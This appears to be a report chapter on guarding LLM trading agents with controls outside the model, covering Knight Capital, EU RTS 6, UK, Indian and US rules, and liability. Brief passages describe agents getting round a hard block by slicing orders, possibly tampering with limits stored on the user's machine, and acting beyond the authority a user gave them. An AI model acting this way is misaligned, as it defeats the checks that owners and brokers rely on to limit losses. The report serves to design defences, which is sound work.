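### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

One of the most expensive failures of such limits involved no AI. It happened at Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case against the firm, describes what went wrong.

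Knight's router took customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders for the exchanges. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once it had filled a parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if it had run.

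In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

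When the market opened at 9:30, customer orders that reached the eighth server switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after it had filled the parent orders. Staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven good servers, which then began running Power Peg too. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million and later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

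The SEC faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. The router traded nearly 1.9 million shares for each small customer order, so a simple program that compared the two totals and could block orders would have stopped the excess almost immediately.

Knight had limits, but they could not block these orders. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, which Knight had not connected to anything that could stop an order. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed the limit in about a second. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening, but their screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. A cap on order prices did not apply because the orders had arrived before the market opened.

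The SEC also concluded that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the loss. That check would have caught only this particular mistake, while comparing incoming and outgoing orders works whatever the cause. The comparison is a better example for LLM agents because nobody can list all their possible mistakes in advance.

### Five checks before an order leaves

The European Union requires firms covered by its algorithmic trading rules to run several pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market. Article 15 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, known as RTS 6, includes the five in the table. The table applies them, with invented limits, to the agent from the Velmora example, which has $75,000 and usually buys about $15,000 of stock at a time.

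| Control and example limit | A faulty order it catches | A faulty order it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar: within 5% of the last price | A bid of $500 for Velmora at $50, after the model misplaces a decimal point | A purchase at $50.05 because of a false headline |
| Maximum order value: $20,000 | 3,000 Velmora shares instead of 300, worth $150,000 | Another $15,000 of Velmora when the account already holds $60,000 of it |
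| Maximum order volume: 3,000 shares of a $2 stock | 5,000 shares, from an agent that meant to spend $5,000 | A sale of 2,500 shares that should have been a purchase |
| Message limit: 30 a minute | A loop that cancels and resubmits the same order hundreds of times | A single order for the wrong company |
| Execution throttle: three runs of a strategy an hour | An agent that forgets its purchases and buys 300 more shares every five minutes | The first three of those purchases |

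Limits on value and volume catch different errors. An order for 5,000 shares at $2 is worth only $10,000, so it could pass the value limit even if the share count is a mistake.

The throttle stops the whole strategy instead of a single order. After a set number of repeats, the system switches off until a designated staff member turns it back on. This may be the most useful of the five controls for an LLM agent, because an agent with a false memory can repeat the same mistake in orders that each look normal.

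In February, the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, published non-binding guidance on these controls (ESMA, 2026). ESMA expects firms to set limits that account for the full range of possible trading signals, including those from generative AI. A model's typical orders are a poor guide to those limits because a model that orders 300 shares in 999 runs might order 30,000 in the next. ESMA also expects firms to test the controls before use and count how often each is triggered. The limits have to fit the account as well, since a $20,000 maximum would not protect a customer with $1,700.

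### Hard blocks, soft blocks and sliced orders

A hard block stops an order, and the trader cannot override it. Changing the limit requires a review that involves the firm's risk and compliance staff. A soft block has a lower threshold and gives a warning that the trader can dismiss. ESMA considers hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones. It also advises that soft blocks take some effort to dismiss, such as entering the order again.

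Having to resubmit an order after a soft-limit warning slows down a person, but an LLM agent can simply resubmit it, so the warning needs to go to a person. With a hard limit of $20,000 and a soft limit of $16,000, for example, code could hold an $18,000 order until the owner had looked at it.

An agent may also get around a hard block while trying to finish its task. If the broker rejects an order for 3,000 Velmora shares because it exceeds $20,000, the agent may send ten orders for 300 shares each, all of which pass. Under ESMA's guidance, a hard block should prevent this kind of slicing.

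Execution software also routinely splits a large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders, so ESMA expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total of child orders. Suppose the agent correctly orders 300 Velmora shares and the software splits them into three child orders of 100. If a fault makes the software keep sending child orders, as happened at Knight, the parent order and every child order remain within their limits. Only the running total shows that the firm has bought 900 shares instead of 300.

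That total should include orders still waiting in the book. Otherwise an agent could send five orders of $15,000 before the first one filled, and each would pass the check. RTS 6 requires firms to count every order as soon as they send it, whereas Knight's position limits did not count unfilled orders.

### Kill switches, loss limits and capped accounts

A kill switch cancels a system's unfilled orders and stops it from sending new ones. The European Commission's standard requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unfilled orders immediately. Firms must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. This lets them stop one faulty agent without stopping the rest.

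The switch has to work without a call to the model. Wang and Saxena found that TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, took more than four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration. At the average rate at which Knight built up unwanted positions, four more minutes of trading would have added about $590 million. A model that has misinterpreted the situation might also fail to stop trading.

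A kill switch cannot undo completed trades, and someone or something has to activate it. RTS 6 requires a firm's monitoring system to produce alerts within five seconds of a problem, but staff also need to know when to disconnect a system. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in that decision.

A loss limit halts the agent or sells its holdings once the account has lost a set amount. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, where many agents owned the same stock, automatic sales after a 3% loss usually made the price collapse, so they recommend halting the agent instead. Halting is less clearly the better choice for a single account, because it leaves the owner holding shares that may keep falling. An owner who has borrowed money may prefer to sell before the broker does.

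The simplest cap on losses is a dedicated account like Robinhood's, provided that the agent can only buy shares with the cash in it.

Options make losses harder to cap. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell shares at a fixed price. Suppose an agent sells a put on 100 shares at $100, buys another at $95 for protection, and receives $100 overall. It can lose at most $400. Wang and Saxena calculate that without the protective put, the position could lose $9,900. A limit on the price paid or received for the options would not distinguish between these two positions. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend that code outside the model calculate the largest possible loss on the whole position before sending the order.

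### What limits on one account cannot prevent

An agent can stay within every limit set for it and still lose much of its money. Suppose an agent with $75,000 buys and resells $15,000 of stock ten times a day, and each round costs 0.12%. If its forecasts are worthless, it loses about $180 a day on average, or about $45,000 in a year. A daily loss limit of 1%, or $750, would rarely stop it. A 15% limit on total drawdown would work better here, stopping the agent after about three months.

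Limits on individual accounts also do not restrict the combined effect of many accounts. If 7,500 agents each sell $2,000 of Velmora in the same minute, every order may be small, reasonably priced and sent only once. A broker could notice its own customers' combined sales and slow them, but it does not see the orders at other brokers.

A rule that responds to price can help without coordination, because the same fall is visible from every account. Wang and Saxena tested a rule that froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. They also tested capping each position at 300 shares and halting any agent that had lost 3%. The table shows the average largest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents in their simulated market.

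| Limits outside the model | Fake headline | Large seller | Shock about the size of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze plus position and loss limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze and the limits together prevented the agents from causing a crash or making one worse. In 15 variations of the simulation, the largest fall stayed within 1.1 percentage points of what it was without agents. With only the position and loss limits, a crash still occurred in 6% of runs with the fake headline, because the agents sold before they had lost anything.

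The freeze sometimes stops trading when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, it halted the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. A less sensitive trigger reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

These results probably overstate what the same rules would achieve in a real market. The limits applied to all the simulated agents, but a broker cannot impose its rules on other brokers' customers. A freeze would also stop any agents that were buying. Real bargain hunters may not keep buying as the simulated ones did.

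### What published designs include

Of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena examined, seven had an official code release. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model, and none of the seven releases enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the LLM. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is only a number that the model writes in its report. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither. Two other releases, ContestTrade and FinRobot, run model-written code directly on the user's machine, so the agent might be able to tamper with a limit stored there.

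The seven releases are academic code, and none can send an order to a broker. A company that builds a product from one may add its own limits, and the broker would also check any orders it received. Wang and Saxena used an LLM for much of the code review, but its three runs agreed on 89% of the ratings, and a separate automated search confirmed that none of the releases contained code for sending orders.

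The finding matters most to people who connect a free trading system to their own brokerage account. TradingAgents has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to find again. Anyone who trades with its code has to add limits outside the model or rely entirely on the broker's.

### When human approval helps

A person who approves orders is also a check outside the model, and can judge whether a trade makes sense as well as whether it is too large. Approval helps most when an order is large, unusual and not urgent. It also helps when the person can learn something the agent cannot, such as by phoning Velmora to ask whether police have really arrested its chief executive.

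Human approval is less useful for fast strategies, because nobody can review a trade that has to happen within a second. For slower strategies, each approval request should include a limit price, in case the price moves during the wait, and should expire without placing the trade if nobody responds.

Habit is a harder problem, because people tend to accept a computer's advice even when it is wrong (automation bias). Wang and Saxena argue that a medical reviewer who approves a hundred correct drafts a day is poor at spotting a single corrupted one, and the same is probably true of a customer approving trades. If one order in 200 is bad, a customer who gets forty requests a day will see a bad one about once every five trading days, among 199 good ones.

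Reviewing a few orders carefully is probably better than approving many quickly. Forty approvals at five seconds each take 200 seconds, enough time to spend 100 seconds on each of two orders. Rules can select the orders that most need attention, such as any above 10% of the account, any in a company the agent has never traded, or any based on a single unconfirmed story. The size threshold should apply to the running total of orders, since an agent could otherwise stay below it by sending many small ones.

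Random sampling is better at finding persistent faults. If 2% of an agent's orders are faulty and a person checks 50 orders chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty order is about 64%. But a sample of 50 out of 1,000 orders has only a 5% chance of including a single disastrous order, and the check may come after the trade. An owner with enough time should therefore use a threshold before trades and a random sample afterwards. Wang and Saxena still list how to choose which actions need approval, and how to keep reviewers alert, as an open problem.

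Under the European Commission's standard, people decide some exceptional cases, such as whether to restart a strategy after the throttle has switched it off. A firm can send an order that its controls have blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk staff have verified it and a designated person has authorised it. In both cases an automatic check has already flagged a possible problem, so the reviewer has a specific reason to look closely.

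## What European, British and Indian rules count as algorithmic trading

European law requires most of these controls only from firms that engage in algorithmic trading, so a firm has to know whether its use of an LLM fits the legal definition. Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment firms and trading venues, defines trading as algorithmic if a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order "with limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether to place the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only route or confirm orders, or process them without determining any parameter.

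ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) interprets this definition broadly. Trading counts as algorithmic even if the algorithm determines only one parameter of an order, and automatically splitting a large order into smaller ones also counts. The briefing is not binding, and a court could disagree with it, but ESMA wrote it for national regulators to use when they authorise and inspect firms.

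### Four uses of an LLM

The table applies ESMA's reading to four ways traders at an EU investment firm could use an LLM to trade Velmora shares.

| Use of the LLM | What sets the order's terms | Algorithmic trading? | Who has the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot suggests Velmora, and a trader writes the order | The trader | No, unless software executes the order | Nobody, unless software executes the order |
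| A chatbot fills in an order for 300 shares, and a trader approves it | The chatbot | Yes | The trader's firm |
| A firm feeds LLM forecasts into its execution algorithm | The LLM and the execution algorithm | Yes | The firm |
| A private customer's agent trades through a broker | The agent | Yes | Not the customer, but in some arrangements the broker |

According to ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017), an algorithm that only tells a trader about an opportunity is outside the definition, as long as the execution is not algorithmic either. The case is harder when a chatbot recommends "300 shares at no more than $50.05" and the trader copies those figures into an order form, because the trader may not have decided anything in the order. ESMA's briefing excludes only systems where a person determines every parameter, so copying the figures would probably count as algorithmic trading. The trader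 could reply that considering and adopting the figures is a decision, and an inspector would have trouble proving otherwise.

When the chatbot fills in the order itself, a firm might argue that the trader's approval is more than "limited" human intervention. ESMA rejects this argument because an algorithm still chose the price or quantity. A related regulation supports ESMA. Its British version, in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, treats human intervention as limited or absent if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order. The chatbot makes such decisions when it generates the order, so the trader's later approval still counts as limited intervention.

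The same article refers to decisions made "according to pre-determined parameters", so a firm could also argue that an LLM is not covered because nobody wrote down its logic. But this reading would exempt the least predictable systems from rules meant to control unpredictable trading, and ESMA's briefing explicitly includes strategies driven by machine learning.

Approval can still reduce the firm's duties. The European Commission's standard, RTS 6, exempts an algorithm from testing if it only makes investment decisions and people carry out its orders by non-automated means. A firm could use this exemption if its trader phones the approved order through to another person, but probably not if the trader's click sends the order to the exchange electronically.

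A firm that feeds LLM forecasts into an execution algorithm is clearly trading algorithmically, since the execution alone would qualify. ESMA's list of covered activities also includes models that influence an algorithm's decisions without taking part in execution, so the firm has to test the LLM as well as the software that sends the orders.

### Who answers for a private customer's agent

The duties in MiFID II apply to investment firms and some other members of trading venues. An investment firm provides investment services to others or trades professionally, and a person who lets an agent manage $1,700 of savings does neither. Whether the broker has duties for the agent's orders depends on how those orders reach the exchange.

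The law is clearest for direct electronic access, where the customer sends orders straight to the exchange using the broker's trading code. If the customer is not an investment firm, ESMA considers the broker solely responsible for the customer's compliance. Under RTS 6, the broker must vet the customer's strategies and systems beforehand and pass every order through controls that only the broker can change. If the customer uses third-party trading software, the broker must also make sure the software has equivalent controls. All this would probably cost the broker more than it earns from a $1,700 account.

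With consumer apps, the broker usually receives the customer's order and sends it on, so the customer has no direct access to the exchange. Under ESMA's briefing, a firm that executes orders from another market participant's algorithm is itself engaged in algorithmic trading. Read literally, this would make the broker responsible for orders from customers' agents, but ESMA's example involves two firms, and it is unclear whether private customers count as market participants. According to ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2016), a broker that only forwards orders to another firm is not trading algorithmically. The firm that executes them may then have the duties of an algorithmic trader without knowing that an agent wrote the orders.

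A broker that builds the agent into its own app is more clearly engaged in algorithmic trading, because its own system chooses the terms of the order. Depending on how much freedom the customer gives the agent, the broker may also be providing portfolio management, which MiFID II defines as managing clients' portfolios at the firm's discretion under a mandate. An independent company that runs agents for paying customers could also be providing portfolio management, which might make it an investment firm even if it considers itself a software business.

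Even when the broker has to comply, the rules on algorithmic trading give the customer limited protection. They are meant to prevent faulty orders, market abuse and disorderly trading, so an agent that loses half of an account while staying within every limit may not break any of the rules.

### The duties that follow

Before using a trading algorithm, a firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its use. Under RTS 6, the firm's test methods must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. These requirements are harder to meet with an LLM because it can pass a test and then fail it on the next run. To allow a cautious start, the firm must also set limits in advance on the number of instruments and venues, the positions, and the price, value and number of orders.

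The firm has to test again after each material change. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. It recommends that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component, replace a supplier or data feed, or change how the algorithm chooses price, timing or quantity. Rewriting an LLM agent's prompt would often count as a material change. The firm must record what the change was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it.

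At least once a year, the firm has to stress-test its systems with twice the highest volume of messages, and twice the highest volume of trades, from the previous six months. If it measures volume by the day and its peak was 50,000 messages, it would test with 100,000. If the agent depends on a hosted LLM, the vendor's servers may fail or refuse requests before the firm's own systems do, so a test that leaves them out could overstate capacity. The volume tests also don't measure whether the agent's trading decisions are sound, since a system can process 100,000 mistaken messages on time.

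The stress tests are part of an annual self-assessment. The firm's risk management staff write a validation report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. ESMA expects firms to go through RTS 6 article by article, and asks national regulators to check whether the assessment takes AI into account.

Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. An LLM's own account of a trade would be a poor way to meet this expectation, because such accounts often misstate the real reasons. A firm can more reliably explain what information the model receives, how it behaved in repeated tests, and which limits apply to its orders. That may be enough for a general understanding,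 but it will not show why the agent bought Velmora on a particular morning.

A firm that buys its algorithm from someone else remains fully responsible for these duties, and must have enough knowledge and documentation of the product to comply with them. ESMA adds that the firm should be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. With a hosted LLM, the firm's own code can do this by no longer sending orders.

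### When the vendor updates the model

Hosted models create a problem that RTS 6, which dates from July 2016, was probably not written to address. RTS 6 requires a review before any material change, and a vendor's update to the model fits ESMA's definition of one. A firm cannot review an update it does not know about, so using a model name that automatically points to the vendor's newest version is hard to reconcile with the rules.

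The simplest solution is to run a downloaded model on the firm's own machines. A firm that prefers a hosted model can ask the vendor for a fixed version and for notice before it is withdrawn. Some vendors offer fixed versions for a limited period. The firm then tests the replacement as it would a new algorithm, while the old version keeps trading or the agent stays switched off.

Contracts can help with requirements that a firm cannot meet alone. ESMA accepts arrangements in which the provider of a trading system commits to keeping it compliant, although the firm remains ultimately responsible. A company that sells a general-purpose LLM may be unwilling to make that commitment, since it did not design the model for trading.

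Firms can also look for unannounced changes by running the same stored market situations through the agent every day. Suppose the agent proposed a purchase in 30% of 400 situations during the original tests and now does so in 42%. The difference of 12 percentage points has a standard error of at most about 3.4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the firm should stop the agent and investigate. Rare faults are much harder to find this way. An error that appears in one situation in 1,000 would be absent from a set of 400 about two times in three.

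An agent's memory can cause similar trouble even if the vendor does nothing. Each stored belief may affect later orders, so the agent can behave differently in December than it did when the firm tested it in June. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Firms can reduce this risk by repeating their tests with a copy of the agent's current memory instead of an empty memory.

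### Why the AI Act does not treat trading as high-risk

The EU's AI Act reserves most of its obligations, such as technical documentation and human oversight, for high-risk systems. According to *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a system can qualify either as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys, or by having a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act.

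Algorithmic trading is not on that list, which mostly covers decisions about individual people, such as whom to hire or whether someone is creditworthy. An agent that buys Velmora makes no such decision, and it can harm strangers only through market prices. According to Simon and colleagues, draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 also exclude stock trading from essential services, which include bank accounts and mortgages because people need them to take part in society or improve their standard of living.

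An AI-driven crash could hurt more people than an unfair hiring tool, so there is a case for adding trading to the list. The main argument against adding it is that MiFID II already regulates trading algorithms, whether or not they use AI. The list is reviewed every year, and ESMA describes the exclusion as current, not permanent.

Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July. The legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists 11 changes, none of which adds trading to Annex III. The obligations for the uses listed there now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

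Some parts of the Act can still apply to a trading agent. ESMA notes that transparency duties apply if the agent deals directly with people, as a chat assistant in a broker's app does. Companies that supply or use any AI system must also take measures to support AI literacy, though the 2026 amendments softened this duty. According to the law firm William Fry, the draft guidelines would classify a system with several purposes as high-risk as a whole if even one of those purposes is high-risk. An assistant in a financial app that both traded shares and assessed mortgage applicants would therefore be high-risk.

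### The United Kingdom

The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. The Handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, defines *algorithmic trading* almost exactly as MiFID II does. The FCA could therefore treat the four uses of an LLM as ESMA does, but ESMA's briefing has no force in the UK.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and most clearly defined what counted as a material change. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small. Other firms had compliance staff with too little technical knowledge to challenge the traders, and some self-assessments left out outsourcing. The FCA obtained formal attestations from two of the firms to make sure they improved, according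 to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

The findings on third-party algorithms are the most relevant to LLMs. Most firms used their own algorithms, but those that used third-party ones relied on the vendors' simulation tests, and some had a poor understanding of how the vendors had developed them. A firm that trades with a hosted LLM may be in a weaker position than these firms, because the vendor of a general-purpose model may never have tested it in a simulated market. The review covered only ten firms and did not assess LLMs separately, so it cannot show how common this problem is.

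The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets further expectations for British banks in its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024. The statement has five principles for model risk management, the process of validating, monitoring and auditing a firm's models. A bank should identify its models and classify them by risk, govern them properly, develop and use them soundly, have independent staff validate them, and limit the harm when a model performs badly. The PRA's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative inputs and outputs, so it probably covers an LLM that turns headlines into recommendations to buy or sell.

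These principles deal more directly with bad forecasts than RTS 6 does. A bank that follows them should ask whether the LLM can forecast at all, and a validator should notice if the only evidence is a backtest on years covered by the model's training data. But SS1/23 applies only to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. It does not cover most independent trading firms or any private customers.

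UK regulators can also fine or ban a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's defined area of responsibility, but they have to show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Under SS1/23, banks should make a senior manager responsible for model risk management as a whole. A manager who had insisted on a fixed model version and fresh tests before each update would have a good defence if the agent then caused a breach, much stronger than that of a manager who had let the vendor replace the model without notice.

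### India's rules for private customers

India has specific rules for algorithms that retail investors use. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, a circular that the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued on 4 February 2025, makes brokers responsible for algorithms that reach the market through their programming interfaces. A company that supplies such an algorithm is legally the broker's agent. SEBI does not regulate these suppliers, but they must register with the stock exchanges before brokers may deal with them.

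The broker needs the exchange's permission for each algorithm and for every later change to it. Every algorithmic order must carry an identifier issued by the exchange, which can use a kill switch on all orders with the same identifier. To make users traceable, brokers may accept connections only from approved internet addresses and must use two-factor authentication and a separate key for each supplier and customer. The broker alone must handle customers' complaints about algorithmic trading.

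SEBI had planned to start the framework in August 2025, but many brokers were not ready. SEBI (2025) then set a series of deadlines. From 5 January 2026, it barred brokers that had missed them from accepting new customers for this kind of trading. The framework has applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026.

An LLM agent from an outside supplier would almost certainly be what SEBI calls a black-box algorithm, one whose logic the user does not know and cannot replicate. The supplier must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on the algorithm. If the logic changes, the supplier must register the algorithm again as a new one. Taken literally, this rule could require a new registration whenever the LLM's vendor updates the model, which is stricter than the European duty to retest. The circular does not mention LLMs, so it is uncertain whether exchanges will apply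 the rule this way.

Customers who program their own algorithms have to register them only if the algorithms place more than a set number of orders per second. This threshold suits fast conventional programs better than LLM agents, which may need minutes for each decision. A customer's home-made agent could therefore trade without registration, however poor its forecasts. A registered algorithm may trade only for the customer and the customer's spouse, dependent children and dependent parents.

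India's definition of automated trading is also different. The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) defines it as software that generates orders and sends them to the exchange without anyone having to enter them manually. A chatbot that fills in an order and waits for a person to submit it might fall outside this definition, although ESMA interprets the European definition as covering it.

The identifiers could make it easier to stop faulty agents during a crash, since the exchange would know which orders came from a registered algorithm. But they don't show which LLM an algorithm uses. If ten suppliers built their agents on the same model, the exchange would see ten different identifiers and would need more information from the suppliers to recognise that all ten agents might make the same mistake.

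## Who answers for an AI agent's trades in the United States

In the United States, responsibility for an AI agent's trades depends on older laws that give customers, brokers and advisers different duties, because the country has no rule for AI agents equivalent to India's, which holds the broker responsible for a customer's trading algorithm.

Suppose an American customer puts $10,000 into a dedicated brokerage account and connects an agent bought from a small software company. That company built the agent on a general-purpose LLM from a large AI developer. The agent reads a false report that a larger carmaker will buy Velmora Motors, and buys 160 Velmora shares at $56 each. Velmora denies the report, the price returns to $50, and the customer has lost $960.

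### The customer

The customer bears the loss first, because the order came from the customer's account with the customer's permission. Under the E-SIGN Act, a federal law from 2000, a contract made by software can be valid if the software's action is legally attributable to the person being bound. A customer who connected the agent and let it trade on its own would struggle to argue that the order was unauthorised, though the argument would be stronger if a thief had taken over the agent.

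The customer also has duties to other investors, since the rules against fraud and manipulation apply to everyone who trades. Buying on a false report doesn't break these rules. An agent that began spoofing without instructions would be a harder case, because the ban on spoofing depends on intent. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, the lawyer Joseph A. Hall starts from a cyberattack in which OpenAI's agents hacked a third party without human instruction, and asks whether anything could replace intent as the test when no person is behind a financial crime.

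### What the broker must check

The broker's clearest duty comes from SEC Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. It covers any broker that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar electronic market, or that lets customers do so in its name.

Such a broker needs automatic controls that block any order that would take the customer over a preset credit limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or seems to duplicate an earlier order. The controls must also block orders that break short-selling rules or are for securities the customer may not trade. Only approved people and accounts may use the trading system, and the broker's surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades.

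With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so it cannot rely on limits built into the agent. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The SEC's case against Knight Capital was its first under this rule.

The rule applies to an LLM's orders because it applies regardless of who or what wrote them. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2010, some brokers were letting customers send orders to exchanges in the broker's name without any checks. The SEC responded by making brokers check every order, whatever the customer's reasons for sending it. Unlike a European firm, an American broker therefore doesn't have to decide whether an agent's trading counts as algorithmic.

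If the agent had ordered 1,600 Velmora shares by mistake, the cost of $89,600 would have exceeded the customer's limit, and the broker should have blocked the order. The order for 160 shares passes every check because the customer can afford it, the price is close to the market, and the agent sent it only once.

More than one broker may handle the order. Many retail brokers send customers' orders to a wholesale trading firm, which either fills them itself or passes them to an exchange. The wholesaler must check any order it passes on, but its customer is the retail broker, so its credit limit may reflect the retail broker's total orders rather than one person's $10,000. The retail broker still has a strong reason to check each account, because it may have to cover what a customer cannot pay.

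### Supervision and FINRA's guidance

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the SEC's oversight. Its Rule 3110 requires each broker to supervise its staff through a system reasonably designed to make them comply with securities law and FINRA's rules.

The rule does not require a broker to judge the forecasts of a customer's agent, because the agent is not on the broker's staff. But brokers must watch for manipulation by customers. If an agent repeatedly sold shares from one of the customer's accounts to another, making the stock look more heavily traded than it was, the broker's surveillance should detect this.

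A broker that uses an LLM in its own business has more to supervise. In its December oversight report, FINRA (2025) reminded brokers that its rules are meant to be technologically neutral and apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. It suggested that brokers test models for accuracy, store prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people review the results. A broker that did all this would have much of what a reviewer needs to reconstruct a trade.

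In the report, FINRA also warned that AI agents may act beyond the authority a user meant to give them, that their multistep reasoning is hard to audit, and that a poorly designed reward could lead them to harm investors. It asked brokers to consider how to track agents' actions and where to involve people in the process. The report creates no new legal requirements.

On 27 January 2026, FINRA followed with a post by Ruppert, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, on the types of agent that brokers were starting to explore. It listed six, including "trade execution agents" that analyse the market, devise strategies and carry out trades with varying human oversight. The post set no limits on these agents.

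FINRA's next oversight report, on 7 December 2026, was more cautious. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), a quarter of FINRA's member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA's suggested safeguards for agents included keeping them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether, so a broker that followed this suggestion could not use a trade execution agent.

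FINRA's advice concerns agents that brokers use themselves, but some brokers give customers' agents this same access to trading. Its strictest suggestion therefore does not cover the customer's agent that lost $960. The difference is partly justified, because a broker's own agent could damage many accounts, while a customer's agent can usually trade in only one.

### When an agent's output counts as a recommendation

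The broker would have had much stricter duties to the customer if it had recommended the Velmora purchase itself. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a broker that recommends a trade to a retail customer must have a reasonable basis to believe that the trade is in the customer's best interest, and must not put its own interests first. The agent put 90% of the account into one stock because of a single unconfirmed report, which would be hard to defend under that standard.

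Whether a message is a recommendation depends on the circumstances, especially whether the customer could reasonably take it as a call to trade. The more closely a message is tailored to one customer, the more likely it is to be a recommendation. "You have $10,000 available, so buy 160 Velmora shares now" would probably be one if it came from the broker, while a page of general company news would not.

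Brokers that connect outside agents try to avoid this duty. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* includes a notice that information from the AI integration is not the broker's advice or recommendation. The notice is probably right when the customer chose the agent and the broker only supplied the connection. It would help the broker less if the broker had promoted that agent or its trading ideas.

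An agent built into the broker's own app differs because the broker chooses the available models and presents their answers to the customer. Better Markets' *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information* (2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's errors and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The Canadian decision does not bind American courts, but a broker that blamed its own agent would be making a similar argument.

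If the built-in agent trades without approval, the broker may also need to register as an investment adviser. Brokers are exempt only if their advice is incidental to their brokerage business and they receive no special payment for it. Since 2019, the SEC has said that unlimited discretion over a customer's account goes beyond incidental advice.

### The agent's maker and the model's developer

The company that sold the agent may also be an investment adviser, which the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines as anyone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. An adviser has a fiduciary duty, which means it must act with care and loyalty in the client's interest. Robo-advisers, which are automated services that choose portfolios for customers, already register under this law.

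The maker could argue that it sells a tool, like a spreadsheet, and that the customer decides how to use it. That argument is plausible if the customer wrote the strategy and the agent only carried it out, but much weaker if the customer typed "grow my savings" and the agent chose Velmora. The maker also could not easily rely on the exclusion for newspapers and similar publications, because it protects impersonal advice and the agent acted on one customer's account.

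The model's developer is less likely to be in the business of giving investment advice, because it sells a general-purpose LLM that also drafts emails and writes code, and it may never learn that an answer led to an order. That argument would be weaker if the developer marketed its model for choosing shares.

The SEC has not settled these questions. Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026) reports that Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, said in February that it was an open issue whether AI tools could count as investment advice or require registration.

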